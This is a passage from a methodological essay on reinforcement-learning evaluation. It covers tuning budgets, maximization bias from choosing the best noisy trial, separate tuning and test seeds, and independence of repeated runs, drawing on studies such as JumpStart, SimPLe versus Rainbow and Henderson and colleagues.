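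Curves that never cross support a stronger claim. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compared SAC with six variants that train the critic differently. Standard SAC trains it on targets that combine one step of real reward with the critic's own estimate of the rest. Two variants use λ-returns, which average over targets containing different numbers of real steps. SAC-λ calculates these from fresh experience, and SAC-λ-R from stretches of older experience in a replay buffer.

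Kleuker and colleagues drew about 64 configurations per algorithm on each of 14 tasks, with three or five seeds each, for about 27,000 runs in all. Their budget curves show the expected score of the best configuration shared by all tasks in a group. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, SAC-λ-R led at every budget and SAC-λ came second, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the tuning budget. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, most of the curves overlapped. PQN, an algorithm without a replay buffer that they included for reference, gained the most from extra configurations, so it would have looked worse after a short search than after a long one.

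If anything, the search favoured standard SAC, because Kleuker and colleagues centred the ranges on a configuration tuned for it. Some variants also have extra hyperparameters, so the same number of configurations covers their search space more thinly. This makes the win for SAC-λ-R more convincing and the ties on discrete tasks less convincing. The left-hand ends of the curves are only approximate, because the configurations came from a quasi-random sequence, and a small random subset of them is less evenly spread than a real quasi-random search of the same size.

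### JumpStart

JumpStart is the largest test of how tuning affects rankings. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on 114 recorded datasets, using ten algorithms for imitation and offline reinforcement learning. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per policy. They chose configurations using random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator, an adaptive tuner that models which settings have scored well and which have scored badly.

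Tuning reversed the order of two well-known offline algorithms. With their published hyperparameters, BCQ scored higher than IQL across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL had the higher interquartile mean (IQM) and the smaller average shortfall from the policy that collected the data.

Omi and colleagues then tested how many trials a smaller search needed before its ranking of the algorithms agreed with that of the full search of about 200 trials. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so if five are reversed, τ is (40 − 5) / 45 ≈ 0.78.

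In continuous control, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle, probably because the strongest algorithms often had similar scores. Two algorithms that will end at 0.90 and 0.91 can both be within a few per cent of their final scores after 50 trials and still be in the wrong order. On Atari games, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search.

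Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, though they warn that rankings in continuous control can still change with further tuning. That range is easier to justify for finding a good policy than for comparing algorithms. Even 50 trials take about 300 GPU-hours for one algorithm on one dataset, at six GPU-hours per policy. The study also can't show that 200 trials are enough, because it judges smaller searches by their agreement with the full 200-trial search, which necessarily agrees with itself.

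Experimenters with a limited budget have to divide it between trying more configurations and repeating each one with more seeds. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied across configurations and across seeds in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The variation across configurations was larger in 92 per cent of the combinations, and in 83 per cent after outlying configurations were removed. Among the top quarter of configurations, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

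Extra seeds therefore can't make up for a search that has missed the good region. Ten random draws are usually enough to reach it, with a 94 per cent chance of including at least one configuration from the top quarter (1 − 0.75^10). After that, seeds matter about as much as the choice between good configurations. Omi and colleagues also scored each algorithm by the average of its top quarter instead of by separate runs with new seeds. In continuous control, the two methods gave similar rankings, with a τ of 0.94 on the IQM and 0.83 on the average shortfall.

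An algorithm's untuned results depend on whose default settings are used. Omi and colleagues built new defaults for six algorithms by taking the median of each hyperparameter among the best tenth of configurations on a set of environments. On 25 other environments, the IQM was 0.47 with a standard library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. When two algorithms are compared "out of the box", their results may therefore differ mainly because of how much tuning other people had already done.

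Even with more tuning, a ranking still depends on the choice of tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures in 24.7 per cent of the sets. With sets of 20, this fell to 15.5 per cent.

### SimPLe against Rainbow

The length of each run can also decide a comparison, especially when one algorithm's settings were chosen for longer runs. This happened in 2019 to Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) presented SimPLe, which learns to predict a video game's next frames and trains a policy with PPO inside the predicted game. Each run took only 100,000 steps in the real game, equivalent to about two hours of play, and 15.2 million in the predicted one.

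Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe was more sample-efficient than a highly tuned Rainbow on almost all of the 26 games tested. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. But they had tuned Rainbow for runs of a million steps, because researchers did not usually test such algorithms with only 100,000 steps.

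Within months, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides challenged the result in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). They argued that a replay buffer is a kind of model that reproduces past experience without error. An algorithm that replays real experience often enough should therefore learn at least as well as one that trains on imperfect predictions starting from the same states. To test this, they changed three of Rainbow's settings.

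| | Original Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Steps between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps of real reward in each target | 3 | 20 |

Waiting 20,000 steps is trivial in a run of 50 million but uses up a fifth of a run of 100,000. With the original settings, the short run would have had about 20,000 updates, compared with about 98,000 after retuning. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the retuned version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25 per cent higher at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, even though they had not tuned it exhaustively.

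Those figures refer to the first version of SimPLe. In a later revision of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues compare an improved SimPLe with the retuned Rainbow and concede a tie, with 13 games each. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, also found a 13–13 split with a separately retuned Rainbow. These counts don't support the abstract of the revised SimPLe paper, which still gives SimPLe the win in most games, or Castro's (2025) description of the properly tuned Rainbow as "significantly stronger" in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*.

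SimPLe and Rainbow performed about equally well at equal steps, but Rainbow would have been far ahead at equal compute. Kielak reports that SimPLe takes more than three weeks to train on 100,000 steps, and that its reinforcement learning alone needs almost four times as many network updates as Rainbow.

Researchers still use very different run lengths on Atari. Castro lists experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and attributes the variety mostly to available computing power and partly to arbitrary choice. He also cites Ceron and colleagues (2024), who show that the ranking of algorithms can be highly sensitive to run length.

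### How the best settings move with compute

If the best settings change with run length, experimenters can try to measure and predict the change. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did this for A2C, an on-policy algorithm closely related to A3C, on two games, Starpilot and the more complex Craftax. At each of seven compute budgets, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on networks of four sizes. Because noise can make the wrong configuration look best, they resampled the seeds many times and fitted curves to all the configurations that performed best in any resample.

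The best batch size, B, followed a power law, B = a × C^d, where C is the compute and a and d are constants for each game. The exponent d was 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with ten times the compute, the best batch is about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax. In Starpilot, the formula gives a batch of about 200 at the smallest budget and 3,000 at the largest. A batch size tuned at the smallest budget would therefore be about 15 times too small at the largest.

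The best learning rate hardly changed, with an exponent of −0.023 in Starpilot. For Craftax, the exponent is small and positive in the paper's text but −0.082 in its table, perhaps because the table's fit includes the largest budget. Either way, the best learning rate changed much less than the best batch size.

Zheng and colleagues tested these formulas by fitting them to budgets up to 10^16 and predicting the best settings at 10^17. The predicted settings earned a return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best in the grid, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8. Two algorithms could be tuned this way on short runs and then compared on long ones, with far less compute than a full search at the larger budget. However, the exponents differ between games and may differ between algorithms, so each algorithm would need its own fit.

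Compute also has to be divided between network size and experience. Zheng and colleagues found that for every tenfold rise in compute, network size, measured in operations per frame, should grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the number of frames by about 3.7. With this division and 10^19 operations, their agent reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum score in Craftax, compared with 20.6 per cent for the best previously published result. But their agent had 135 billion frames of experience and the earlier one had 4 billion, so the scores provide little evidence about which algorithm is better at equal steps.

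The Craftax experiments also produced two curves that cross twice. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent first learns to fight enemies and later learns to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. In their account, the agent stops fighting during this change, so it does not need a larger network to hold both skills. The smaller network then has the advantage because it sees more frames for the same compute. A comparison at only one of these budgets would have missed the reversals, and a straight line through the first two would have wrongly predicted that the smaller network would win at 10^15.

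### Extrapolating or comparing at one point

Language-model training has its own studies of this kind. Among those that Zheng and colleagues cite is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who fit curves of performance against compute and separate the ceiling a method approaches from the speed at which it gets there. A simple curve with both properties is

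score = start + (ceiling − start) × C / (C + H),

where C is the compute and H is the compute at which the method is halfway to its ceiling. Suppose, to invent an example, that two methods start at 20. Method A has a ceiling of 60 and is halfway after 100 GPU-hours, and method B has a ceiling of 80 and is halfway after 400.

| GPU-hours (invented example) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
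| 200 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| 500 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 2,000 | 58.1 | 70.0 |

At 200 GPU-hours, method A leads method B by almost 7 points, so A is the better choice for someone who will stop there. At 2,000 GPU-hours, B leads by 12 points. A curve fitted to the first 200 hours could reveal this reversal, provided that the runs have gone far enough to show the curve bending. The early part of a curve shows how fast a method learns long before it shows the method's ceiling. After only 20 GPU-hours, for example, B would score 22.9, and a method with a ceiling of 50 that is halfway there after 200 GPU-hours would score 22.7, a difference that ordinary noise would hide.

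The measure of performance also matters, because average return can jump when an agent discovers a new source of reward. Zheng and colleagues could not extrapolate average return reliably, so they used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Two agents play the same set of game levels, the one with the higher return on a level wins it, and the win rates determine the ratings. Ratings rose steadily with compute, but they are relative to the other agents in the experiment and don't show how well an agent does the task.

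Curves fitted to results up to 10^17 operations predicted ratings at 10^18 operations fairly well. The errors were equivalent to about 6 percentage points in win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 10^19 operations, the predictions were about 80 rating points too high in both games, equivalent to about 11 percentage points in win rate. If curves extrapolated that far put two algorithms 50 rating points apart, their order would be uncertain unless both predictions were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

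Budget curves for tuning are not suitable for extrapolation. Neither estimate can exceed the best recorded score, so the curve flattens as n approaches N even if a larger search would find a much better score. A flat right-hand end is therefore no evidence that tuning is complete. *Show Your Work* makes no claim about budgets beyond the recorded trials.

Extrapolating is safer than comparing algorithms at one budget when the intended run is much longer than the experimenter can repeat, the curves have begun to bend, and a held-back run at a larger budget has confirmed the fit. Each algorithm's settings should also change with the budget, or the curve may describe a configuration that suits only short runs. In the physics-prediction study, for example, the best network changed when the time limit rose from 12 to 36 hours. When the experimenter can test at the budget people will use, comparing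 the algorithms directly at that budget is safer, because the result doesn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve.

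## Choosing the best configuration from noisy trials

A search keeps the configuration with the highest score, but that score is an average over a few seeds, so part of it is luck. The winner usually has both good settings and lucky seeds, so its score tends to fall when an experimenter trains it again with the same settings and new seeds.

### How much the best score exaggerates

The effect is easiest to calculate when luck is the only difference between configurations. Suppose that all of an algorithm's configurations have the same true average return, and that returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. If each trial averages three seeds, the trial scores have a standard deviation of 10 / √3, or about 5.8. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of n trials exceeds the true average by about

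e(n) × σ / √k,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, k is the number of seeds per trial, and e(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Since e(10) is 1.54 and e(100) is 2.51, the best of 10 trials looks 8.9 points too good and the best of 100 looks 14.5 points too good.

| Seeds per trial | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
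| 1 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

If algorithm A gets 100 trials and an equally good algorithm B gets 10, a paper that reports search scores will show A ahead by 5.6 points. Giving both algorithms 100 trials removes this false lead only if they are equally noisy. An algorithm whose returns have a standard deviation of 20 would look 29 points better than it is, which is twice the error for an algorithm with a standard deviation of 10.

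Budget curves drawn from search scores contain the same error. In this example, the curve would rise by 14.5 points between 1 trial and 100, even though no configuration is better than any other.

In a real search the configurations differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. But noise can also cause a mediocre configuration to be chosen over a better one. Patterson and colleagues, in their guide to experimental design, call the problem maximization bias and compare it to a known flaw of Q-learning, which overestimates values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates.

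In their study of the cross-environment benchmark, Patterson and colleagues simulated searches for DQN on six small tasks to measure the second harm, which is how far the chosen configuration falls short of the truly best one. With ten seeds or fewer, the shortfall was several times larger when they tuned for each task separately than when they chose one configuration for all six. Pooling the tasks helps because each configuration is then judged on more runs, for example 18 with three seeds per task.

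### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Researchers can avoid reporting an exaggerated score by using one set of seeds for the search and a different set for the final runs, and reporting only the final runs. The new seeds had no part in the choice, so the average score over them is an unbiased estimate of the chosen configuration's true score. Choudhary and colleagues' ICU-Sepsis study has this two-stage form, with 8 seeds for tuning and 1,000 for the final runs.

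Small departures from the rule bring back some of the bias. In the example with 100 trials, adding ten new runs to the winner's three tuning runs and averaging all 13 would leave the score about 3.3 points too high (14.5 × 3/13). Retesting the top five configurations with 20 new seeds each and reporting the best retest would leave it up to 2.6 points too high. Retesting several finalists is a sensible way to choose between them, but the final score must then come from a third set of seeds.

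Eimer and colleagues measured the performance gap between tuning seeds and unseen seeds for PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum. They ran each search with 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, then tested the chosen configurations on unseen seeds. The table gives the average results for two of their tuners on Acrobot, where lower is better.

| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
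|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB scores better than random search on the tuning seeds when there are at most five of them, but far worse on new seeds in every row. Choosing between them by tuning scores alone would therefore have led to the wrong tuner.

Random search's gap shrinks roughly in line with the arithmetic, from 59 points with one tuning seed to 11 with three, and with ten seeds the test score is slightly better than the tuning score. DEHB's gap is harder to explain, and something besides lucky seeds probably differed between its tuning and test runs. Eimer and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, meaning that the configuration suits the tuning seeds and not others. But an Acrobot episode loses one point per step and ends after 500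 steps, so an average of 465 means that most of the test runs learned almost nothing. If nine in ten runs failed, a configuration would succeed on all five tuning seeds only once in 100,000 attempts, and these searches had a budget of only ten full runs.

A comparison is most misleading when one method is scored on its tuning seeds and the other on new seeds. On Pendulum, the population-based tuner PB2 scored 77.8 (lower is better) on its single tuning seed and 840.7 on new seeds, while random search scored 168.3 on new seeds. Comparing 77.8 with 168.3 would make PB2 look more than twice as good as random search, although its score on new seeds was five times worse. Eimer and colleagues warn that readers can seldom detect this, because researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning.

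Rerunning the chosen configuration with fresh seeds corrects its reported score, but it can't fix a poor choice of configuration. Avoiding a poor choice requires searching more configurations, using more seeds for each, or both.

### More configurations or more seeds

Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, tested whether it is better to use a fixed number of runs to try more configurations or to run each configuration with more seeds. They tuned PPO on Cartpole with 100 training runs per search, enough for 100 configurations with one seed each, 33 with three or 20 with five. They then trained the winning configuration 20 more times with different seeds and averaged the results. They repeated the whole procedure 40 times to average out the luck of individual searches. They also recorded what each search would have chosen after 25 and 50 runs. Higher scores are better.

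| Random search on Cartpole | 25 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seed per configuration | 112.0 | 130.3 | 139.1 |
| 3 seeds | 85.6 | 102.6 | 123.0 |
| 5 seeds | 69.6 | 89.1 | 105.7 |

Searching with one seed per configuration worked so much better that 25 runs gave a better result than 100 runs with five seeds. The result on a second task, swinging up a pendulum, was less clear. After 25 runs, one seed was again well ahead of five, with an average of −481.8 against −694.0. After 100 runs, five seeds were ahead by −444.6 to −449.3, a negligible difference over 15 repeated searches. Hertel and colleagues write that one seed did better than three or five in both experiments, but their pendulum figures don't fully support this.

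The search ranges probably explain much of the difference between the tasks. On Cartpole, the search varied four hyperparameters and drew the discount factor uniformly from 0 to 1, so only a tenth of the draws were above 0.9. Good configurations were rare, and 20 draws could easily miss them all. The pendulum search varied only two hyperparameters, which 20 configurations can cover reasonably well.

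The best tuner on both tasks was a form of Bayesian optimisation that allows for noise, with averages of 158.3 on Cartpole and −387.3 on the pendulum after 100 runs. It used one seed per configuration and chose the configuration with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one. Its model also uses the results of similar configurations, so a single lucky run has less influence on the choice.

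#### When extra seeds pay

A simple model shows when to prefer more seeds. Suppose that the true scores of the configurations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that seeds add noise with standard deviation σ. The winner's true score then exceeds that of an average configuration by

e(n) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/k)

on average. More configurations raise e(n), and more seeds reduce σ²/k. The next table applies the formula to 900 search runs with σ = 10.

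| Seeds per configuration | Configurations | Gain if τ = 5 | Gain if τ = 10 | Gain if τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 7.2 | 22.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 55.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 10.4 | 23.5 | 48.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 40.7 |

Of these options, one seed is best when results vary twice as much between configurations as between seeds, and ten are best when they vary half as much. The model overestimates the value of very large searches because a normal distribution has no upper limit, while most tasks have a maximum return.

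In the JumpStart results, seeds mattered about as much as settings, but only among the best configurations. This suggests starting with one or two seeds per configuration and giving extra seeds only to the leaders. Omi and colleagues took the configuration at the 95th percentile of each search, instead of the winner, and ran it with five new seeds. With 200 trials, that is roughly the tenth best configuration, which is less likely than the winner to owe its rank to extreme luck.

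#### Dividing 1,000 runs

An experimenter also has to decide how many runs to keep for the final measurement. Suppose an algorithm is allowed 1,000 runs, the average configuration scores 50, and τ and σ are both 10. One plan uses most of the runs for the search, and the other uses most of them for replication.

| Invented example | Mostly search | Mostly replication |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 300 configurations × 3 seeds | 100 configurations × 3 seeds |
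| Final runs | 100 | 700 |
| Winner's score in the search | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| Winner's true score | 74.9 | 71.7 |
| Standard error of the final average | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first plan finds a configuration that is 3.2 points better on average. The second has 600 more final runs, which reduce the standard error by only 0.6 points. I would choose the first, since 100 final runs already measure the winner well. Under either plan, the search score is 7 or 8 points too high, so the final runs are still necessary.

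### The luck of the search

The standard errors in that example measure uncertainty in the chosen configuration's score, not in the algorithm's performance after tuning. A repeat of the search with new random draws would find a different winner. In the model, the winners' true scores vary between searches with a standard deviation of about 6 points under both plans. A standard error of 0.4 would therefore greatly overstate how precisely the experimenter knows what the algorithm can achieve after tuning.

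Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied this problem on five supervised-learning tasks, including image and text classification. Their ideal procedure repeats everything, including the search, for every final score. With T trials per search, k final scores take about k × T training runs, compared with k + T if all the scores share a single search. For 100 trials and 100 final scores, that is 10,000 runs instead of 200. In their experiments, 100 repeats of the ideal procedure took 1,070 hours, while the single-search procedure took 21.

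The cheaper procedure is less precise because all its final runs share the outcome of one search. If V is the variance of a single final score and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same search, the variance of their average is

V / k + ρ × V × (k − 1) / k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρ × V. With V = 100 and ρ = 0.5, ten final runs give a variance of 55 and a hundred give 50.5. Even an unlimited number of final runs would only reduce the variance to 50, the same as two ideal repeats.

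Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend tuning once, then varying every other source of randomness in each final run. For their tasks, this meant varying the split between training and test data, the order of the examples, any random alterations to them, and the network's initial weights. This takes no more computing than varying the weights alone, but it makes the final scores less alike and so lowers ρ. Varying only the initial weights was worth at most about two ideal repeats, however many runs they made, while varying everything except the search was worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task.

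Those figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the sources of randomness are different. The same approach would mean varying the initial weights, the agent's exploration, the starting states and any game levels. Varying these would not remove the randomness of the search itself.

Whether that luck matters depends on the claim. If researchers publish a configuration for others to use, repeated final runs of that configuration are enough. If they claim that algorithm A beats algorithm B after 100 random trials, they need several independent searches for each, as in Hertel and colleagues' experiment. The 1,000 runs in the invented example could cover ten searches of 30 configurations, with three seeds per configuration and ten final runs per winner. The average of the ten winners would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which accounts for the luck of the search. But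 that average would describe the algorithm after only 30 trials, when its expected score is 67.7 instead of 74.9.

### Tuning on the test set

The rule about seeds has a close counterpart in supervised learning, where researchers choose hyperparameters on a validation set and report the score on a separate test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures what happens when researchers tune on the test set instead.

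They trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, using eight types of network on each of five datasets. For each pairing of network and dataset, they ran 30 random searches of 30 configurations, each with a new split of the data. From each search, they selected the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared the two on the test set.

Tuning on the test set raised the average score for each of the 40 combinations of network and dataset. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

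Tuning on the test set changed the rankings more when only one network was tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every network on the test set, the best network on each dataset stayed the same. Only 2 of the 40 networks overtook a rival, and both of those rivals had been ahead by much less than the run-to-run variation. When they tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 moved up.

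If every method has the same number of trials and similar noise, choosing the best trial exaggerates their scores by nearly the same amount, so the effect on the ranking mostly cancels out. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that results tuned on the test set can still be compared with each other, provided researchers disclose the tuning. The usual warning against comparing them with properly tuned results still applies in full.

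A bias smaller than the run-to-run variation can still matter, because averaging over runs reduces noise but not bias. On the simplest image task, the largest network gained 0.97 points from tuning on the test set, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.76. The average of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.32, so the bias is about three times as large as the remaining noise.

The conditions under which the bias cancels are also less common in reinforcement learning. Algorithms often differ in how much their returns vary between seeds, and under an equal-time rule they get different numbers of trials. Fregonara and colleagues studied only random search, and they note that adaptive tuners could exploit the test set more. Reusing the selection seeds for the final evaluation is also harder to justify in reinforcement learning. Labelled test data is scarce, but an experimenter with a simulator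 can always draw new seeds, and the only extra compute is for the final runs.

### What to publish

Readers can check how a paper selected its configurations only if it reports the search as well as the configurations it chose. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026), which compares ways to use an existing controller during reinforcement learning, does this well. It reports that each method had 30 search trials per task, followed by 100 final seeds, or 50 on one task. It also reports that the proposed method had 14 hyperparameters to search and the others 10 or 11, so the same 30 trials covered the proposed method's search space more thinly.

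The report should include the search ranges because they can affect results more than a tenfold difference in the number of trials. It should also give the number of trials and the number of seeds per trial, so that readers can estimate how much the best search score overstates a configuration's true performance. Suppose one algorithm gets 100 trials and another gets 10, with three seeds per trial and a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds. If the first algorithm leads by 6 points, luck alone could account for nearly all of the lead. Eimer and colleagues also ask authors to list the specific seeds used for tuning and testing, and to give the source and tuning history of any settings they reuse from earlier work.

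A paper should state its selection rule, even when it seems obvious. Patterson and colleagues compared four learning rates for DQN on Cartpole. A rate of 2⁻⁹ gave the highest average return, 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best runs, and 2⁻⁷ gave the least severe failures, so three reasonable rules would have chosen three different configurations from the same trials. The paper should also say whether the rule used the return at the end of training or the average over the whole run, since the average favours configurations that learn quickly.

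The most useful thing to release is a file with every trial's hyperparameters and score, including the trials that crashed, as Omi and colleagues did for JumpStart. Readers can then apply a different selection rule or draw a budget curve. They can also check whether configurations similar to the best one scored well, since a high score surrounded by poor ones is more likely to be luck.

The file should list each seed's score separately. If every trial had six seeds, a reader could choose the trial with the best average on three of them and take its score from the other three. Repeating this for random subsets of the trials would give a budget curve without the selection bias and would require no further training.

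## Repeated independent runs

Running the chosen configuration more times with fresh seeds lets an experiment detect smaller differences between algorithms, provided that the runs are independent.

### Why runs differ

In their guide to experimental design, Patterson and colleagues compare the causes of variation between runs to nature and nurture. Nature is the random initial weights of the agent's network, and nurture is the experience the agent learns from, which depends on its random exploration and on chance events in the environment. Small early differences can grow because what an agent has learned affects the experience it collects next.

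Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) cite an experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues that isolated the effect of initial weights by giving a group of agents different weights but the same exploration seeds. Scores varied little early in training, although the researchers had expected noticeable differences from the start. This is probably because agents act mostly at random at first, so the weights hardly affect their actions.

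The order of parallel operations can also make runs differ. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers can give slightly different sums when a graphics processor adds them in a different order. A difference in the last decimal place can change which of two nearly equal actions the agent chooses, and from then on the two runs produce different experience.

Timing can cause larger differences when the simulator and the agent run as separate programs. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested this with Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. With the usual messaging software, actions took effect after a variable number of physics steps, and repeats of the same trial diverged. Their own program applies every action at the next physics step, and 100 repeats with it followed effectively identical paths.

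Haridevan and colleagues then used PPO to train a simulated quadrotor to hover. Five runs with the same seed ended with identical weights and a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The five identical runs count as only one observation. Their standard deviation of zero shows that the program is deterministic, which is useful for finding bugs, but not that PPO is reliable. The standard deviation of 1.27 may also understate the variation between runs, because the environment's seed was fixed in both groups.

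### What makes runs independent

Two runs are independent if good luck in one does not make good luck in the other more likely. Each run therefore needs its own random draws for the initial weights, the exploration and the environment. The experimenter must also choose the seeds before seeing any results, because runs selected for their results are not a random sample. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

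Runs with different seeds can accidentally share simulator seeds. Suppose a program has eight simulators and seeds them with the run's seed plus 0 through 7. The run with seed 1 then uses simulator seeds 1 to 8, and the run with seed 2 uses 2 to 9, so they share seven of the eight. Spacing the run seeds widely avoids this.

Runs can also share an earlier stage of training. In the language-model experiments of Wei and colleagues, all the PPO runs in a setting started from one pretrained critic, so an unusually good or bad critic would have affected all of them. Parallel simulators within a run don't count as repeats, because they all train the same policy, however many there are.

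### Test episodes are not runs

A trained policy's score varies from one episode to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studies this variation in single Atari agents, and uses the term "seeded model" for an agent trained with particular hyperparameters and one seed. Testing a seeded model on more episodes gives a more precise estimate of its performance, but no information about how agents trained with other seeds would perform.

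If an experimenter trains R runs and tests each on E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

σ_run² / R + σ_episode² / (R × E),

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes reduce only the second term.

Suppose that the standard deviation is 10 between runs (σ_run) and 30 between episodes within a run (σ_episode). If one run is tested on 100 episodes, the standard error of the algorithm's mean score is 3 when only variation between episodes is counted, but 10.4 when variation between runs is included. Ten runs with ten episodes each use the same number of test episodes and reduce the standard error to 4.4. If two equally good algorithms had one run each and 100 test episodes per run, a test at the 5 per cent level that treated episodes as independent runs would find a significant difference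 57 per cent of the time.

#### One training draw for every method

In *TANDEM*, Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026) used a protocol that is harder to judge. Their method, TANDEM, trains teams of agents with a centralised critic but reduces the agents' reliance on information they won't have when they act alone. Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared it with six other methods on nine tasks, training each method once per task, always with seed 42, and testing every policy on the same 100 unseen worlds. TANDEM had the highest average on eight tasks and was significantly better than all six other methods on five of them.

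Testing on the same worlds is good practice, because no method can gain from drawing easier ones. But sharing a training seed doesn't prevent a lucky draw from favouring one method, although the paper states that it does. The methods use networks of different shapes, so the seed 42 gives them unrelated initial weights, which can help one method and hurt another. The significance tests show that these particular policies differ, but not whether the methods would rank in the same order if they were retrained.

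On one task, TANDEM scored 6.91 and the next best method, MAPPO, scored 5.48, but a variant of TANDEM that always used the critic's full view scored 9.10. The gap between the two versions of TANDEM is larger than TANDEM's lead over MAPPO, but with only one run of each, nobody can tell how much of either gap is due to luck.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues say that, because their compute was limited, they chose to cover many different worlds instead of repeating the training with other seeds. They clearly disclose that their comparisons are conditional on the shared draw, but their reason is weak because covering many worlds takes little compute. Testing on 100 episodes of 100 steps takes 10,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the 1.2 million used for training, and varying the training worlds adds no steps. Most of the compute went into 126 training jobs, for 14 configurations on nine tasks. If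 all jobs take about the same time, the same number could train the seven main methods with six seeds each on three tasks.

### Two groups of five

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known demonstration that results from a few seeds can mislead. They trained ten agents, differing only in their seeds, to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* had reported a similar result a month earlier for TRPO and for DDPG, an off-policy algorithm.

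This shows that such a result can happen, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would be significant in a valid test at the 5 per cent level. The p-value of 0.0016 should also be treated with caution, because neighbouring points on a learning curve come from the same runs and aren't independent evidence.

Judging curves by eye is riskier. Many papers, including this one, shade one standard error around each average. At any given point in training, two groups of five runs of the same algorithm will show a gap between their shaded bands about one time in five, so a gap is not reliable evidence of a real difference.

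Few papers at the time had enough runs to rule this out. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own, and some papers averaged only their best runs.

### A hundred seeds

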